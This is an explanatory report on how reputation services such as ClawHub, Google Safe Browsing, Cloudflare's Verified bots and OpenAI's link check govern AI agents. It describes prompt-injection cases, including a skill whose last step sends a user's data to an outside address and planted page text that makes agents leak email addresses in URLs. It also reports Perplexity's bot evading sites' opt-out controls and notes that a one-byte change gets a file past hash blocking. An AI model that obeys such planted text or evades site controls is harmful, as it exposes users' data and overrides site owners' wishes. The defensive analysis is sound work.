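# Centralized reputation services as chokepoints for governing AI agents

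## What reputation services are and why agents consult them

A reputation service is an organisation that publishes judgements on whether web addresses, files or software deserve trust. Web browsers have consulted such services for years, and AI agents now do the same. An agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as opening pages, installing tools or making payments, with little step-by-step human direction. Any of these actions can go badly wrong if the page, tool or payee is not what it seems.

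OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers. Its abilities can be extended with skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code. Suppose a user wants share prices and OpenClaw finds a skill called "Yahoo Finance" on ClawHub, a registry (a public catalogue of skills, tools or agents). Before downloading a skill from an ordinary contributor, OpenClaw looks up ClawHub's trust record for it. If ClawHub has marked the release as malicious or blocked it, the installation stops, according to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, the manual for the install command. Neither the agent nor its user has any part in that judgement. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that a single account put more than 300 skills on ClawHub under names such as "Yahoo Finance" and "Google Workspace", and that the malware database VirusTotal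 found malware in all of them.

### The parties and the verdict

In this example, ClawHub is the reputation service, and its operator, the organisation that runs it, is the OpenClaw project. The relying party is whoever consults a reputation service and acts on the answer. Here that is also the OpenClaw project, whose developers wrote the lookup into the install command. In other cases, the agent's developer and the service's operator usually have no connection to each other.

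A verdict is a service's answer on one item, and a feed is the stream of verdicts the service publishes. A verdict can be a label or a score. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists six labels for ClawHub: Pass, Review, Warn, Malicious, Pending and Error. One item can also receive a label from one rater and a score from another. The registry skills.sh displays audits by several security companies. One of them, Gen Digital, rated a skill named "clawhub" a critical risk on 29 March 2026, with the advice "DO NOT USE" (skills.sh, 2026). Another, Snyk, scored the same skill 0.95 for the danger that outside content would steer the agent and 1.00 for the skill's reliance on a program downloaded from an unverified address.

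Listing an item means adding it to a list, and delisting means removing it. Some lists block the items on them and others admit them, so a listing can count for or against an item. ClawHub's moderators can block an entry to different degrees by holding, hiding, quarantining or revoking it. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* provides for lifting a hold once moderators confirm a false positive, which is a harmless item flagged as harmful.

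A chokepoint is a point that so much traffic must pass through that whoever controls it can stop activity everywhere beyond it. Chokepoints appeal to anyone who wants to govern agents because a regulator trying to keep agents away from a dangerous tool could write to the one operator running the chokepoint instead of every agent developer in the world.

ClawHub on its own is a doubtful chokepoint. The OpenClaw command that installs skills from ClawHub can also copy them from a code repository or a folder on the user's disk, and skills from official publishers are exempt from the trust check. Other registries also exist. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five and found that two ran no scanner. One of those two, SkillsMP, indexes more than four million skill files.

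But separate registries can depend on the same scanner. According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip maker NVIDIA, examines skills both at ClawHub and at a rival registry, skillmd.com. ClawHub also uses findings from a scanner by the Chinese company Tencent. ClawHub is therefore a relying party as well as a reputation service, and counting registries will overstate the number of independent assessments.

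The company that decides a verdict can also change while the agent's query stays the same. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) describes how ClawHub began sending every skill to VirusTotal, an outside company, in February 2026. ClawHub automatically approved skills that VirusTotal's AI analysis found benign and blocked downloads of those it found malicious. By September, OpenClaw described VirusTotal as "telemetry", one input among several to ClawHub's own analysis. By 25 November, VirusTotal was no longer on the list of published checks.

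### Two directions of judgement

When OpenClaw looks up a skill, an agent is checking something before using it. Websites also check agents before admitting them. The main subject here is the checks that agents make, but the checks that websites make show the same power applied to agents themselves, and they are more developed.

The best documented case is Cloudflare, a content delivery network, meaning a company whose servers stand between websites and their visitors. Cloudflare keeps a list of what it calls Verified bots, which agents that browse on a person's behalf can apply to join. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, a bot must identify itself in a way that others can check, for instance with a cryptographic signature. It must also keep its request rate reasonable, leave sites unharmed, and obey robots.txt, the file in which a website states what automated visitors may fetch.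 Cloudflare removes bots that break these terms from what it calls the "global allowlist". *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Cloudflare did this in 2025 to the AI search company Perplexity, whose bot, by Cloudflare's account, had tried to get round the controls of sites that had opted out.

Until July 2026, a bot on Cloudflare's list could get in, but access now depends on the bot's category, as The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* explains. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) introduced separate controls for bots that search, bots that collect training data and agents that act for a user. The company also announced that from 15 September 2026 it would by default block agents and training bots on pages that carry advertisements, according to ITdaily's *Cloudflare introduces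 new rules for managing AI bots*. FutureCIO (2026) specifies that the new default applies to new customers. Site owners can change the settings, but Cloudflare gets much of its power in this business from choosing the defaults for those who don't.

In October, Cloudflare introduced a scheme, described in *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), to monitor whether bots follow site rules after it has approved them. It plans to publish a "trust band" for each bot and later let customers set the lowest band they will accept, though Rijo notes that it has given no date for the customer setting.

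A mistaken verdict on a skill cuts its author off from agents, while one on an agent cuts its developer and all that developer's users off from every website that follows the service's list. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Chan expects private companies to build most of these systems and warns that a provider could quietly favour some agents, particularly if it makes its own. Chan had seen no evidence of this and asked only that governments watch for it.

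### Why an agent does not simply decide for itself

Agents encounter unfamiliar items faster than anyone can inspect them. A person who installs a new program once a month can read a few reviews first. An agent may pick a skill, open a dozen pages and choose a payee during a single errand, from catalogues with millions of entries. Looking up an item's reputation takes far less work than inspecting the item, so agents tend to rely on lookups.

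The other difficulty is peculiar to agents, which act on the text they read and can be misled by it. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a skill for summarising a table of data. Its instructions look ordinary until the last step, which tells the agent to upload the table to an outside address, supposedly to validate it. That one sentence is enough to send the data away without any malicious code. OpenClaw said when announcing the VirusTotal partnership that agents "can be manipulated through language itself". Users' habits add to the risk, because many skills come with setup steps, such as pasting a command into a terminal, that users have learned to follow without much thought (VirusTotal, 2026).

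An outside service can check a text before an agent with access to its user's files and passwords reads it. This is safer because a scanner misled by the text only returns a wrong verdict, while a misled agent could lose the user's data.

An outside service is not necessarily a better judge than the agent itself, which can evidently do a fair amount of its own vetting when suitably confined. OpenClaw conceded at the launch that a carefully written injection, meaning text planted to hijack an agent, "won't show up in a threat database". The most accurate of the six detectors that Yang and colleagues tested was skill-vetter, a freely available skill that belonged to no registry and guides a coding agent through inspecting another skill. The researchers ran it with web access and code execution switched off, a sensible precaution that any developer could copy.

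The main benefits of a shared reputation service are that one inspection serves every agent that consults it, and a threat discovered on one machine can be recorded to protect the others. Chan gives the example of several businesses that all manage their stock with an agent from the same AI company. An attacker who plants one malicious text on a supplier's website could hijack all of their agents. If the businesses also share a reputation service, one blocklist entry would protect them all at once, but one mistaken entry would cut an honest supplier off from all its customers just as quickly. Wider use of the service therefore increases both the protection and the danger. Most of the disagreement about such services is over whether better accuracy, quick correction and outside supervision can reduce the danger without giving up the protection.

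### Two precedents and the providers of late 2026

Google Safe Browsing is a list of dangerous sites that browsers check before they open a page. Google has made it free for other companies to use in their own browsers and applications, so its list can determine which pages open in products that Google does not make.

A certificate authority is an organisation that confirms to browsers that a website controls its domain name. Browser and operating-system makers decide which authorities to trust through root programmes. Cloudflare's *Control starts with Transparency* presents the certificate system's tamper-evident public logs as a model for identifying bots.

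At the end of 2026 an agent's developer or a website owner can get verdicts from these kinds of provider:

- Browser makers rate web addresses, and Google serves non-commercial software through Google's *Safe Browsing API* and commercial software through a separate product, Web Risk.
- Malware databases rate files and web addresses, the best known being VirusTotal, which pools the results of about seventy antivirus engines and address-reputation services, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026).
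- Skill registries such as ClawHub and skills.sh rate the skills in their own catalogues, largely with scanners that other companies supply.
- Content delivery networks rate the bots and agents that visit websites, and Cloudflare's directory, BotBase, covers badly behaved ones as well as good ones, as Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* explains.
- Small sellers rate whatever they think agents will ask about: online services on a scale from 0 to 1 (Glama's *TrustScoreAgent*), web addresses at one cent a call (PolicyLayer's *check_url_safety*), or web addresses for AI browsers and agents (Guardio).

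The small sellers' pages are evidence of little more than that the products exist. TrustScoreAgent is, by its own description, an early project with a small dataset and a single operator. The larger providers are also moving towards serving agents. VirusTotal has built an interface for them that gives answers short enough for a model to take in, and says its aim is to "put reputation where decisions happen". The two plugins that demonstrate the idea are community experiments and are not evidence that most agents already make such checks.

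### Questions for judging a service

Someone who has to choose, run, regulate or judge a reputation service needs answers to these questions, and the later ones are hard to settle without the earlier ones:

1. What happens between the agent's request and the block, and who along the way could have decided differently?
2. How many agents depend on the service, and how much of what they do does it actually oversee?
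3. How often does it flag harmless items, and how often does it miss harmful ones?
4. When it gets one item wrong, how many agents inherit the mistake, and by what route?
5. What should an agent do when the service gives no answer?
6. How does the owner of a wrongly listed item find out, and how long does correction take once they complain?
7. Who could press the operator to block things for reasons that have nothing to do with safety, and would anyone notice?
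8. Who can inspect the operator's conduct, and what can they do to it if they dislike what they find?
9. Could several services share the work, and would they really be independent of one another?

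## Following a lookup from the agent's request to the block

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy printer ink, and the agent finds a shop at `shop.example.com/ink/black.html?size=2`. Before opening the page, the agent's software can check the address against Google Safe Browsing's list of unsafe sites. Google compiles the list, but the software's developer chooses how to consult it and what to do about a match, so the shop's chance of getting the order depends on both Google and the developer.

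### How Safe Browsing matches an address

A page's address can be written in many ways, and an attacker could escape the list by using a variant, such as one with an added dot. The client, meaning the software that makes the check, therefore first puts the address into a standard form. Following Google's *URLs and Hashing*, it converts the host name to lower case, removes stray dots and doubled slashes, and decodes escape codes such as "%2F" until none are left. It also rewrites a numeric address in octal or hexadecimal as four ordinary decimal numbers.

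The client then breaks the address into combinations of host and path. The ink shop's address yields eight:

```
shop.example.com/ink/black.html?size=2
shop.example.com/ink/black.html
shop.example.com/ink/
shop.example.com/
example.com/ink/black.html?size=2
example.com/ink/black.html
example.com/ink/
example.com/
```

An address yields at most 30 combinations, from five versions of the host and six of the path. These combinations determine how much a single entry blocks. If Google lists `example.com/`, the check catches every page on the site and all its subdomains, whereas an entry for `shop.example.com/ink/black.html` catches one page. The client never shortens the host past the registered domain to `com` or `co.uk`. It finds that boundary in the Public Suffix List, a separate catalogue of endings under which unrelated people register names. A hosting company that gives each customer a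 subdomain therefore has good reason to be in the catalogue, because otherwise one entry for its own domain would block all its customers.

Next, the client runs each combination through SHA-256, a hash function that turns any text into 32 bytes that look random but are always the same for the same text. It takes the first four bytes of each hash, called the prefix. In the older version of the check, described in Google's *Local List Mode*, the client has already downloaded a list of the hash prefixes of dangerous addresses. If none of the shop's eight prefixes is on the list, the check ends and Google learns nothing about the visit. If one is, the client sends that prefix to Google's server, which replies with every full hash on its list that begins with those four bytes. The client declares the page unsafe only if one of those hashes matches one of its own.

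The second step is needed because four bytes are too few to identify an address. A four-byte prefix has 2³², or about 4.29 billion, possible values. If the list has 4 million entries, all with different prefixes, a random hash has about a one in 1,070 chance of matching one of them. An agent that treated a prefix match as a verdict would therefore reject about one in 135 harmless addresses that, like the ink shop's, have eight hashes, and about one in 36 of those with the full 30 combinations. The chance that a random full hash matches one on the list is below one in 10⁷⁰.

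Google could send every client the full hashes and skip the second step, but 4 million full hashes would take up 128 megabytes on each device, compared with 16 for short prefixes. Short prefixes also protect privacy. If the web had a trillion addresses, about 230 of them would share each prefix, so Google can learn little from a single prefix about which page someone is visiting.

### Checking in real time through a relay

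A downloaded list is always somewhat out of date. Before Google (2024) added real-time checks to Chrome's standard protection, the browser updated its list every 30 to 60 minutes, but most malicious sites existed for less than ten. A phishing site could therefore appear, deceive users and disappear between two updates.

The newer procedure, in Google's *Real Time Mode*, gives the client a second list, the Global Cache, of sites that Google considers probably harmless. If the ink shop is in the Global Cache, the client makes only the older, local check. If not, the client uses a recent answer if it still holds one. Otherwise, it sends the shop's prefixes to Google's server and gets an answer from the current list. If it cannot reach the server, it falls back on the local list. Google's *Overview* calls this a change from "allow-by-default" to "check-by-default".

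So Google decides both which sites are dangerous and which skip the live check. The Global Cache avoids a delay for well-known sites but reduces safety somewhat. If criminals take over an online shop in the cache and Google lists it as dangerous, clients will learn of the listing only at their next update.

Without further precautions, the live check would show Google which network address each prefix came from. Chrome avoids this by sending the prefixes through a relay, a server operated by the content delivery company Fastly. Chrome encrypts the prefixes so that only Google can read them, and Fastly removes the user's network address before passing them on to Google. Neither company can link the prefixes to the user's address as long as the two do not pool their records. Other developers can choose their own relay provider, according to Google's *Safe Browsing Oblivious HTTP Gateway API*.

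The relay also limits what each company could do if pressured to interfere. Fastly could block everyone's lookups but could not pick out those about one shop. Google could not single out a user by network address, but it could tell applications apart, because its sample code puts the developer's API key, which identifies the application, inside the encrypted request. Google could therefore give one developer's agents different answers from another's, although it describes no such practice.

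Google was also preparing to let Chrome load pages while the check was still running. This saves a person a short wait, but it may not be worth the risk for an agent, which can read a page and begin to follow planted instructions before the check finishes.

For developers who find this too much work, Google's *How To Guides* describes two simpler methods. In one, the client keeps no local lists and sends every check to the server. In the other, which is simpler still, the client sends the whole address unhashed. Google's *Terms of Service* allows Google to share addresses submitted that way with third parties, including its other customers. Agent developers should be careful with this method, because an address that an agent composes can contain its user's private data.

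### Checks designed for agents

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit such addresses. The attacker plants text on a web page to get an agent to open an address on the attacker's site that has the user's email address, for example, added to the end. The attacker then reads the email address in the site's logs. The address need not lead to anything harmful, and the agent may request it in the background, for instance to load an embedded image. Safe Browsing is a poor defence here because the attacker's site can be new, and because Google's *Permitted Use* restricts the service to addresses that a browser would show in its address bar, which excludes images and scripts.

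OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, compiled by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, OpenAI checks whether that exact address is in the index. An address the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, so the agent may load it. If the address is missing, OpenAI either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user and asks them to decide. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls this mechanism Safe Url and says it also applies to the company's Atlas browser and Deep Research tool.

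OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites and found it insufficient. A trusted site may redirect visitors to an untrusted one, and a strict list produces so many false warnings that people stop reading them.

The index shows whether an address is public, not whether the page is trustworthy. The check will pass a phishing page that the crawler has visited and fail a harmless page that no public page links to. The ink shop's product page would probably be in the index, but a link to a personal quotation that the shop had emailed to the user would not. The reach of OpenAI's crawler therefore affects which pages agents open automatically, even though OpenAI has not judged the sites.

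*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar check on addresses composed by the model in Google's Chrome agent, along with several other checks. Safe Browsing runs as it does for a human user. A gatekeeping component decides which websites are relevant to the task, and the design lets the agent only read some of them but also click and type on others. On the ink errand, the agent might read a review site but fill in forms only at the shop. The first version had only the list of sites where the agent may both read and act. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the agent proposes and vetoes those that do not serve the user's request. It receives a description of the action but no text from the page, so text on a malicious page cannot reach it directly. Another model checks every page the agent sees for planted instructions.

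Chrome's agent also asks the user before it signs in with a saved password, completes a purchase, or visits a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks.

Safe Browsing is only one of many obstacles in this design. A shop with a clean record can lose an order because a model classified it as irrelevant to the task, and appealing to Safe Browsing would not help its owner. Parker acknowledges that the balance will be hard to get right at first and expects Google to adjust these components to reduce "unnecessary friction".

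The two community plugins for VirusTotal leave more to the agent. When the Hermes agent writes a file, the hermes-virustotal plugin computes the file's hash, looks it up at VirusTotal and adds the verdict to the text that the model reads before its next step. By default, the model can use the file whatever the verdict. A user can switch on hard blocking, but this applies only to exact copies of files that VirusTotal has already flagged. Changing a single byte gives a file a new hash and gets it past the block. VT-sentinel, the plugin for OpenClaw, is stricter. It scans the folders that the agent uses and can quarantine known malware or stop suspicious programs from running.

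Whether an advisory warning or a hard block is better depends on what else the model has read. Information about a file's purpose may help the model recognise a false positive, but an attacker may have supplied some of the text, including an explanation of why the warning can be ignored. Text can't override a hard block, so it will also stop a harmless file that was flagged by mistake, even when there is a good reason to use it.

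### How a website verifies an agent

When the agent reaches the shop, the shop may want to know whose agent it is. Agents have usually identified themselves by a name in the request, which anyone can copy, or by their network address, which may change or be shared by several services. Cloudflare proposed in May 2025 that agents sign their requests instead. Under this method, called Web Bot Auth, an agent's developer publishes a public key on the web, and the agent signs with the matching private key. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the method and is now a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

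If the shop uses Cloudflare, the checks run in this order, according to Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025):

1. Cloudflare looks for three headers in the request: the signature, a description of what it covers, and the web address of the developer's keys.
2. It checks that the request names a key that Cloudflare already knows.
3. It checks that the signature has not expired.
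4. It checks for the tag "web-bot-auth", which shows that the sender meant the signature for this purpose.
5. It reassembles the text that the agent should have signed from the relevant parts of the request.
6. It tests the signature against that text with the public key.
7. If the signature is valid, Cloudflare treats the agent as identified and applies the rules for that agent.

If a check fails, Cloudflare falls back on its older methods of recognising bots.

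A valid signature proves only that the request was signed by someone who holds the private key matching the published one. As Meunier and Major stress, it does not show that the agent is benign or has permission to act as it does. A website that has identified an agent still needs its own policy, or someone else's judgement, to decide whether to admit it.

The second check gives Cloudflare more power than the draft standard requires. Meunier and Major designed the protocol so that an agent and a website need no previous relationship, and the website may fetch an unknown key from the address in the request. Cloudflare accepts only keys it already knows, so a developer must register first, as Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* explains. Mismatched formats can also exclude developers by accident. In late August 2026, Cloudflare accepted the address of a developer's keys only in an older format, but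 the September draft requires agents to use a newer one, so a developer who followed the draft exactly would have failed Cloudflare's verification.

Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature is not evidence against the sender. But Cloudflare said in 2025 that it would tighten its requirements and limit the fallback to older methods as the system matured. The more it does so, the more its register of keys will work as a list of the agents allowed to enter.

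### Who controls each setting

Four decisions determine the consequences of a lookup: what label an item gets, how strong the evidence must be, what happens after a bad verdict, and how long the answer stays in use. Different parties make these decisions in each design.

| System | Who decides the label | Who sets the threshold | What follows a bad verdict | How long the answer lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
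| Safe Browsing | Google | Google | The client's developer decides | Until an expiry time that Google sends with the answer |
| OpenAI's link check | OpenAI, through its crawler | OpenAI, which requires an exact match | OpenAI redirects the agent or asks the user | OpenAI's announcement gives no figure |
| Chrome's agent | Google, through its models and lists | Google | Chrome stops the action, has the agent replan or asks the user | Website permissions last for one session |
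| hermes-virustotal | VirusTotal | VirusTotal, for exact copies only | The model decides, unless the user has switched on blocking | Verdicts stay in the model's context for at most one session |
| Web Bot Auth at Cloudflare | Cloudflare, which registers keys | Cloudflare, which requires every check to pass | Cloudflare tries older methods, and the site owner's rules apply | Until an expiry time that the agent puts in the signature |

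Developers differ most in the action their agents take when a site is listed. Two developers could use the same Safe Browsing list, and one might show the user a warning while the other had the agent buy its ink elsewhere without telling the user. Google suggests showing a warning, moving a message to the spam folder or asking for extra confirmation, though its terms also allow blocking. A regulator who examined only the list would miss the difference between the two agents, even though the shop might still make the sale after a warning and would lose it if the agent bought elsewhere.

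The threshold is less flexible. Safe Browsing gives the client no score, so a developer can choose which kinds of threat to check for but cannot require stronger evidence before blocking a site that the user depends on. A service that published scores would let developers set the threshold themselves, but they would then need to know how reliable the scores were.

The longer software keeps an answer, the longer a mistake can persist after it has been corrected. Google forbids developers to treat an address as unsafe unless they have received fresh data within the past 30 minutes. A browser can easily comply, but an agent with long-term memory might note that the ink shop is dangerous and avoid it for months after Google has removed the listing. That would break Google's rule, but Google would have trouble noticing because the agent would have stopped looking up the address.

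The same problem arises with admission. Meunier and Major's draft provides no way to revoke a stolen key. The developer can remove the key from the published list, but websites will accept it until their saved copies of the list expire, which takes a day in the draft's example. Signatures can expire much sooner. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, while Cloudflare considers a minute often sufficient. Cloudflare keeps no record of signatures it has already seen, so anyone who captures one can reuse it until it expires. Shorter lifetimes reduce both dangers, but websites and agents must then renew their information more often, which makes them more dependent on services being reachable.

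### People override warnings and software usually obeys

A browser warning normally has a way past it, and a fair number of people take it. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), used data from Firefox and Chrome to observe how people responded to more than 25 million warnings. The share who continued to the site varied widely:

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
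|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Faulty encryption certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Later work found some reason behind these choices. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi et al., 2014) reports that Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites that were new to them. Their responses were unpredictable for sites they had visited before, and on some days they ignored more than half of those warnings. Wording and layout also matter. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt et al., 2015) reports that after a redesign of Chrome's certificate warning, nearly 30% more of the people who saw it turned back, although most still did not understand the risk. These rates are more than ten years old, and browsers have since changed the warnings, so they are a rough guide at best.

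Suppose Google lists the ink shop by mistake and 1,000 people try to visit it in Chrome. At the 2013 rate for malware warnings, about 230 would continue and 770 would leave. If the visitors were instead 1,000 agents whose developers had made Google's verdict binding, all 1,000 would leave. The shop would lose about 30% more visits, which is serious but not a drastic change. If the listing were correct, the binding verdict would prevent about 230 visits to a dangerous page. The difference would be much larger for certificate warnings, which most Chrome users ignored.

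The numbers don't show who notices a warning. A person who turns back has seen the warning, which Google requires to name Google as the source, and can complain to the shop or try again next week. When an agent gets a bad verdict and picks another shop, the user receives the ink and may never learn that anything happened. The shop's owner sees only that orders have fallen. The people most likely to override a warning are customers who already know the shop, and they have the best grounds for doubting the warning. They can be wrong, since criminals do break into familiar sites, but an agent that starts every errand afresh has no such experience to draw on.

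A developer who makes the lookup result binding also treats as certain what the service's operator describes only as a suspicion. Google requires developers to use words such as "suspected" or "possible" in warnings to users, and to say in their documentation that the service produces both false positives and false negatives. The response sent to the client, however, just says "UNSAFE", without any of these qualifications.

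### Responses short of a block

A doubtful verdict could lead to a restriction instead of a refusal. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero, proposes this for agents that hand tasks to one another. An agent with little reputation would work under tight limits, such as a cap on the value of its transactions, and earn more freedom as others come to trust it.

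The same approach would suit the ink shop. If a service labelled it suspicious, the agent could read the page but not sign in, or could spend no more than $50. If one in five shops with this label is fraudulent, the expected loss is $200 on a $1,000 order but only $10 on a $50 order, and the honest shops can still make small sales. Chrome's distinction between reading a site and acting on it is a restriction of this kind. Websites can similarly use Web Bot Auth to recognise an agent and slow it down without banning it.

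A spending cap on each agent does little to limit a fraudster's total takings, since a fake shop that attracts 10,000 agents can still collect $500,000. Only someone who sees many agents' transactions, such as a payment company or the reputation service itself, could cap the total, and that would give a central body more decisions to make. Spending caps also don't protect secrets such as passwords. An agent that sends a password to the wrong site has lost it completely, so the agent has to be limited in what it can send, as in OpenAI's and Chrome's checks on addresses.

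Asking the user is the other common compromise, but the click-through studies suggest doing so sparingly. OpenAI worries that frequent prompts will teach people to approve them without thinking. The best questions are ones the user can answer better than the service. Most users know whether they have bought ink from that shop before, for example, but few can tell whether a security company has labelled an address correctly.

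## Measuring a service's reach and the oversight it gives

The best evidence that a few well-placed companies can disrupt a harmful trade comes from email spam. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues found in *Click Trajectories* (2011) that three banks collected the payments for over 95% of the goods that spam advertised. These banks were the kind of chokepoint that a regulator of agents would need, though they were not reputation services. Honest businesses depend on banks too, so the same reach makes mistakes more harmful.

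### Three banks behind most spam

The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites with a crawler and grouped similar pages. They focused on medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. About 69,000 domain names selling these goods belonged to 45 businesses, known as affiliate programmes, which ran the shops and paid spammers a commission on sales.

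The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, using a new prepaid Visa card for each, and 76 reached authorisation. The card issuer's records showed which bank was acting for the seller, and only 13 banks appeared. The 95% figure is weighted by the amount of spam advertising each programme, so it measures advertising, not sales. The researchers also assumed that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, which the test purchases confirmed with two exceptions.

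Banks were not the only suppliers that sellers had in common, but they were much the hardest to replace:

| What the seller needed | How concentrated the supply was | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| A domain name | One Russian registrar had almost 40% | Often less than $1, from any of about 900 registrars |
| A web server | One Romanian company had just over 10% | As little as $30 a month, from thousands of providers |
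| A bank that accepts card payments | Three banks had over 95% | At least five days and sometimes weeks |

A seller who lost a domain name could be selling again within minutes. But in four more months of test purchases, the researchers saw many programmes change banks and only one bank they had not seen before.

Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed a "financial blacklist" of banks. American card-issuing banks would refuse certain kinds of online payment to the listed banks, and investigators would keep the list current with a modest number of test purchases. An honest online pharmacy that used a listed bank would also have lost its American customers. The researchers conceded that the goods might be legal in the countries where the banks were located, so the list would have applied American rules in countries whose people had not voted for them.

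### What enforcement achieved

Card companies and brand owners began acting on the same idea around this time. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) note in *Priceless* that several of them had reached it independently, so their actions can't all be credited to the study. From June 2011, Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk merchants and raised its fines. A brand owner could buy a counterfeit, report the sale to Visa or Mastercard, and have the card company press the seller's bank to act.

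McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years. For each merchant account that went out of use, they recorded what happened when they next tried to buy from the programme:

| Next purchase | Accounts without a complaint | Accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 67 of 185 | 5 of 48 |
| Went through a different bank | 84 of 185 | 33 of 48 |
| Never succeeded | 34 of 185 | 10 of 48 |

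Complaints usually made a seller switch banks and seldom put it out of business. Switching was still costly, because banks hold back part of a risky merchant's revenue as security, and a seller who left under suspicion could forfeit more than $1 million. The comparison is weak evidence at best, because the numbers are small and brand owners chose whom to complain about.

The clearest success was against pirated software. One campaign targeted every programme selling it, and then each new account a programme opened. Several programmes closed, and a member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM is the trade's name for pirated software). Online pharmacies had more money and held out longer. In 2010 they correctly labelled about 90% of their card payments as pharmacy sales. After Visa singled out those labels, the pharmacies increasingly disguised payments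 as purchases of groceries, cosmetics and other goods, until about 70% were mislabelled.

Sellers also learned to avoid investigators. Two software programmes stopped selling the brand whose owner had complained, so that owner had no grounds to complain again. Some pharmacies demanded photo identification from new customers, but this drove away so many real customers that a spammer reported completing only about one order in ten. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* later described how rogue payment companies shared blacklists of suspected test buyers, in effect running a reputation service of their own.

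The software campaign is the more useful precedent for designing a control on agents. It worked because sellers needed card payments, had few banks to choose from, and faced persistent opponents. A reputation service that lacks any one of these advantages will probably be less effective, however many customers it has.

### Watching agents through a list

Card companies could police merchants partly because every sale left a record with them. Cloudflare can similarly observe the bots and agents that visit its customers' websites, and its scheme for monitoring Verified bots, announced on 16 October 2026, uses those observations. According to Rijo, the system was already running inside the company by then.

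The system checks whether a bot obeys robots.txt and whether it slows down when a website returns error code 429 ("Too Many Requests"). Cloudflare uses these observations to assign the bot a trust band, a range that shows how consistently it respects sites' wishes. Cloudflare distinguishes this from risk, which concerns a single request and can change from moment to moment. When the company took Perplexity off the verified list in 2025, it could only keep or remove the bot. A trust band allows a milder response, and possibly an earlier one.

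A single website would struggle to do this itself. Suppose an agent ignores one in 50 requests to slow down, and a small site sends it two such requests a month. The site would wait about two years, on average, to catch the agent once. A company that handles traffic for 10,000 such sites would see about 400 violations in the first month.

Cloudflare gains oversight of whether an agent follows websites' rules for automated visitors. An agent could obey every robots.txt file and still book the wrong flight or pay with a stolen card, and neither of Cloudflare's checks would detect it.

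Agents that serve many people are also hard to rate with a single band. In its rules for Verified bots, Cloudflare separates "direct" bots, which a single operator controls, from "intermediaries", which act for a wide range of users. If one user in 1,000 employs a browsing agent to scrape websites against their owners' wishes, the agent's band will either hide that user or penalise the other 999. Cloudflare acknowledges that a website may trust the company behind an agent without trusting everyone who uses it, and is experimenting with giving the site information about the end user. That would make the oversight more precise but reduce users' privacy.

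Tang and Saadé (2026) also support this approach in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, recommending that an agent's permissions depend on its observed behaviour and be revocable at any time. Microsoft funded the white paper, which comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Large companies have also begun to agree on designations. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an "Accountable" designation as part of a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft, which is meant to let site owners stay in search results while refusing AI training. The more companies honour a designation, the more a bot's operator could lose if it is withdrawn.

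### What a service cannot reach

A reputation service has power only over those who consult it and those who must get past someone who does. Merchants who sold through spam had little choice but to accept card payments. McCoy and colleagues cite one large online pharmacy that got over 95% of its revenue that way. Agents have more ways around a reputation service. A developer can leave out the lookup, a website that doesn't use Cloudflare doesn't have to consult a trust band, and an agent that works through its user's own browser can appear much like the user to a website.

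An operator's share of lookups therefore overstates its control. Suppose that:

- agents look up 40% of the pages they open
- one service answers 60% of those lookups
- three quarters of the software that consults the service obeys its verdicts

The service returns answers for 24% of the pages (0.4 × 0.6) and can stop visits to 18% of them (0.24 × 0.75). A regulator needs the 18% figure to estimate how much an order to the operator would achieve, although the operator will naturally quote the 60% when selling its product.

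The remaining 82% is unlikely to be a random sample, because someone who builds an agent to commit fraud has no reason to include a check that might get in the way. Lookups made by agents are therefore better at protecting well-meaning users from bad websites than at protecting anyone from bad agents. Protecting people from bad agents requires a check the agents can't avoid, such as one at the website or the payment company.

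### How to measure concentration

Reach describes one service. Concentration describes how far the whole market depends on a few, and measuring it takes three steps:

1. **List the relying parties.** These are the agent developers, registries and websites that consult each service. For every one of them, record what kind of item it asks about, because a service with a small share of all lookups may still answer nearly every question about skills.
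2. **Weight them by agent activity.** A developer whose agents make a billion lookups a month matters more than one whose agents make a thousand. Levchenko and colleagues found that weighting could transform the picture. When they counted affiliate programmes, no registrar served a substantial fraction of them, but when they weighted by spam volume, one registrar had almost 40%.
3. **Trace each service to its upstream data.** Two services with different names may be passing on the same company's verdicts.

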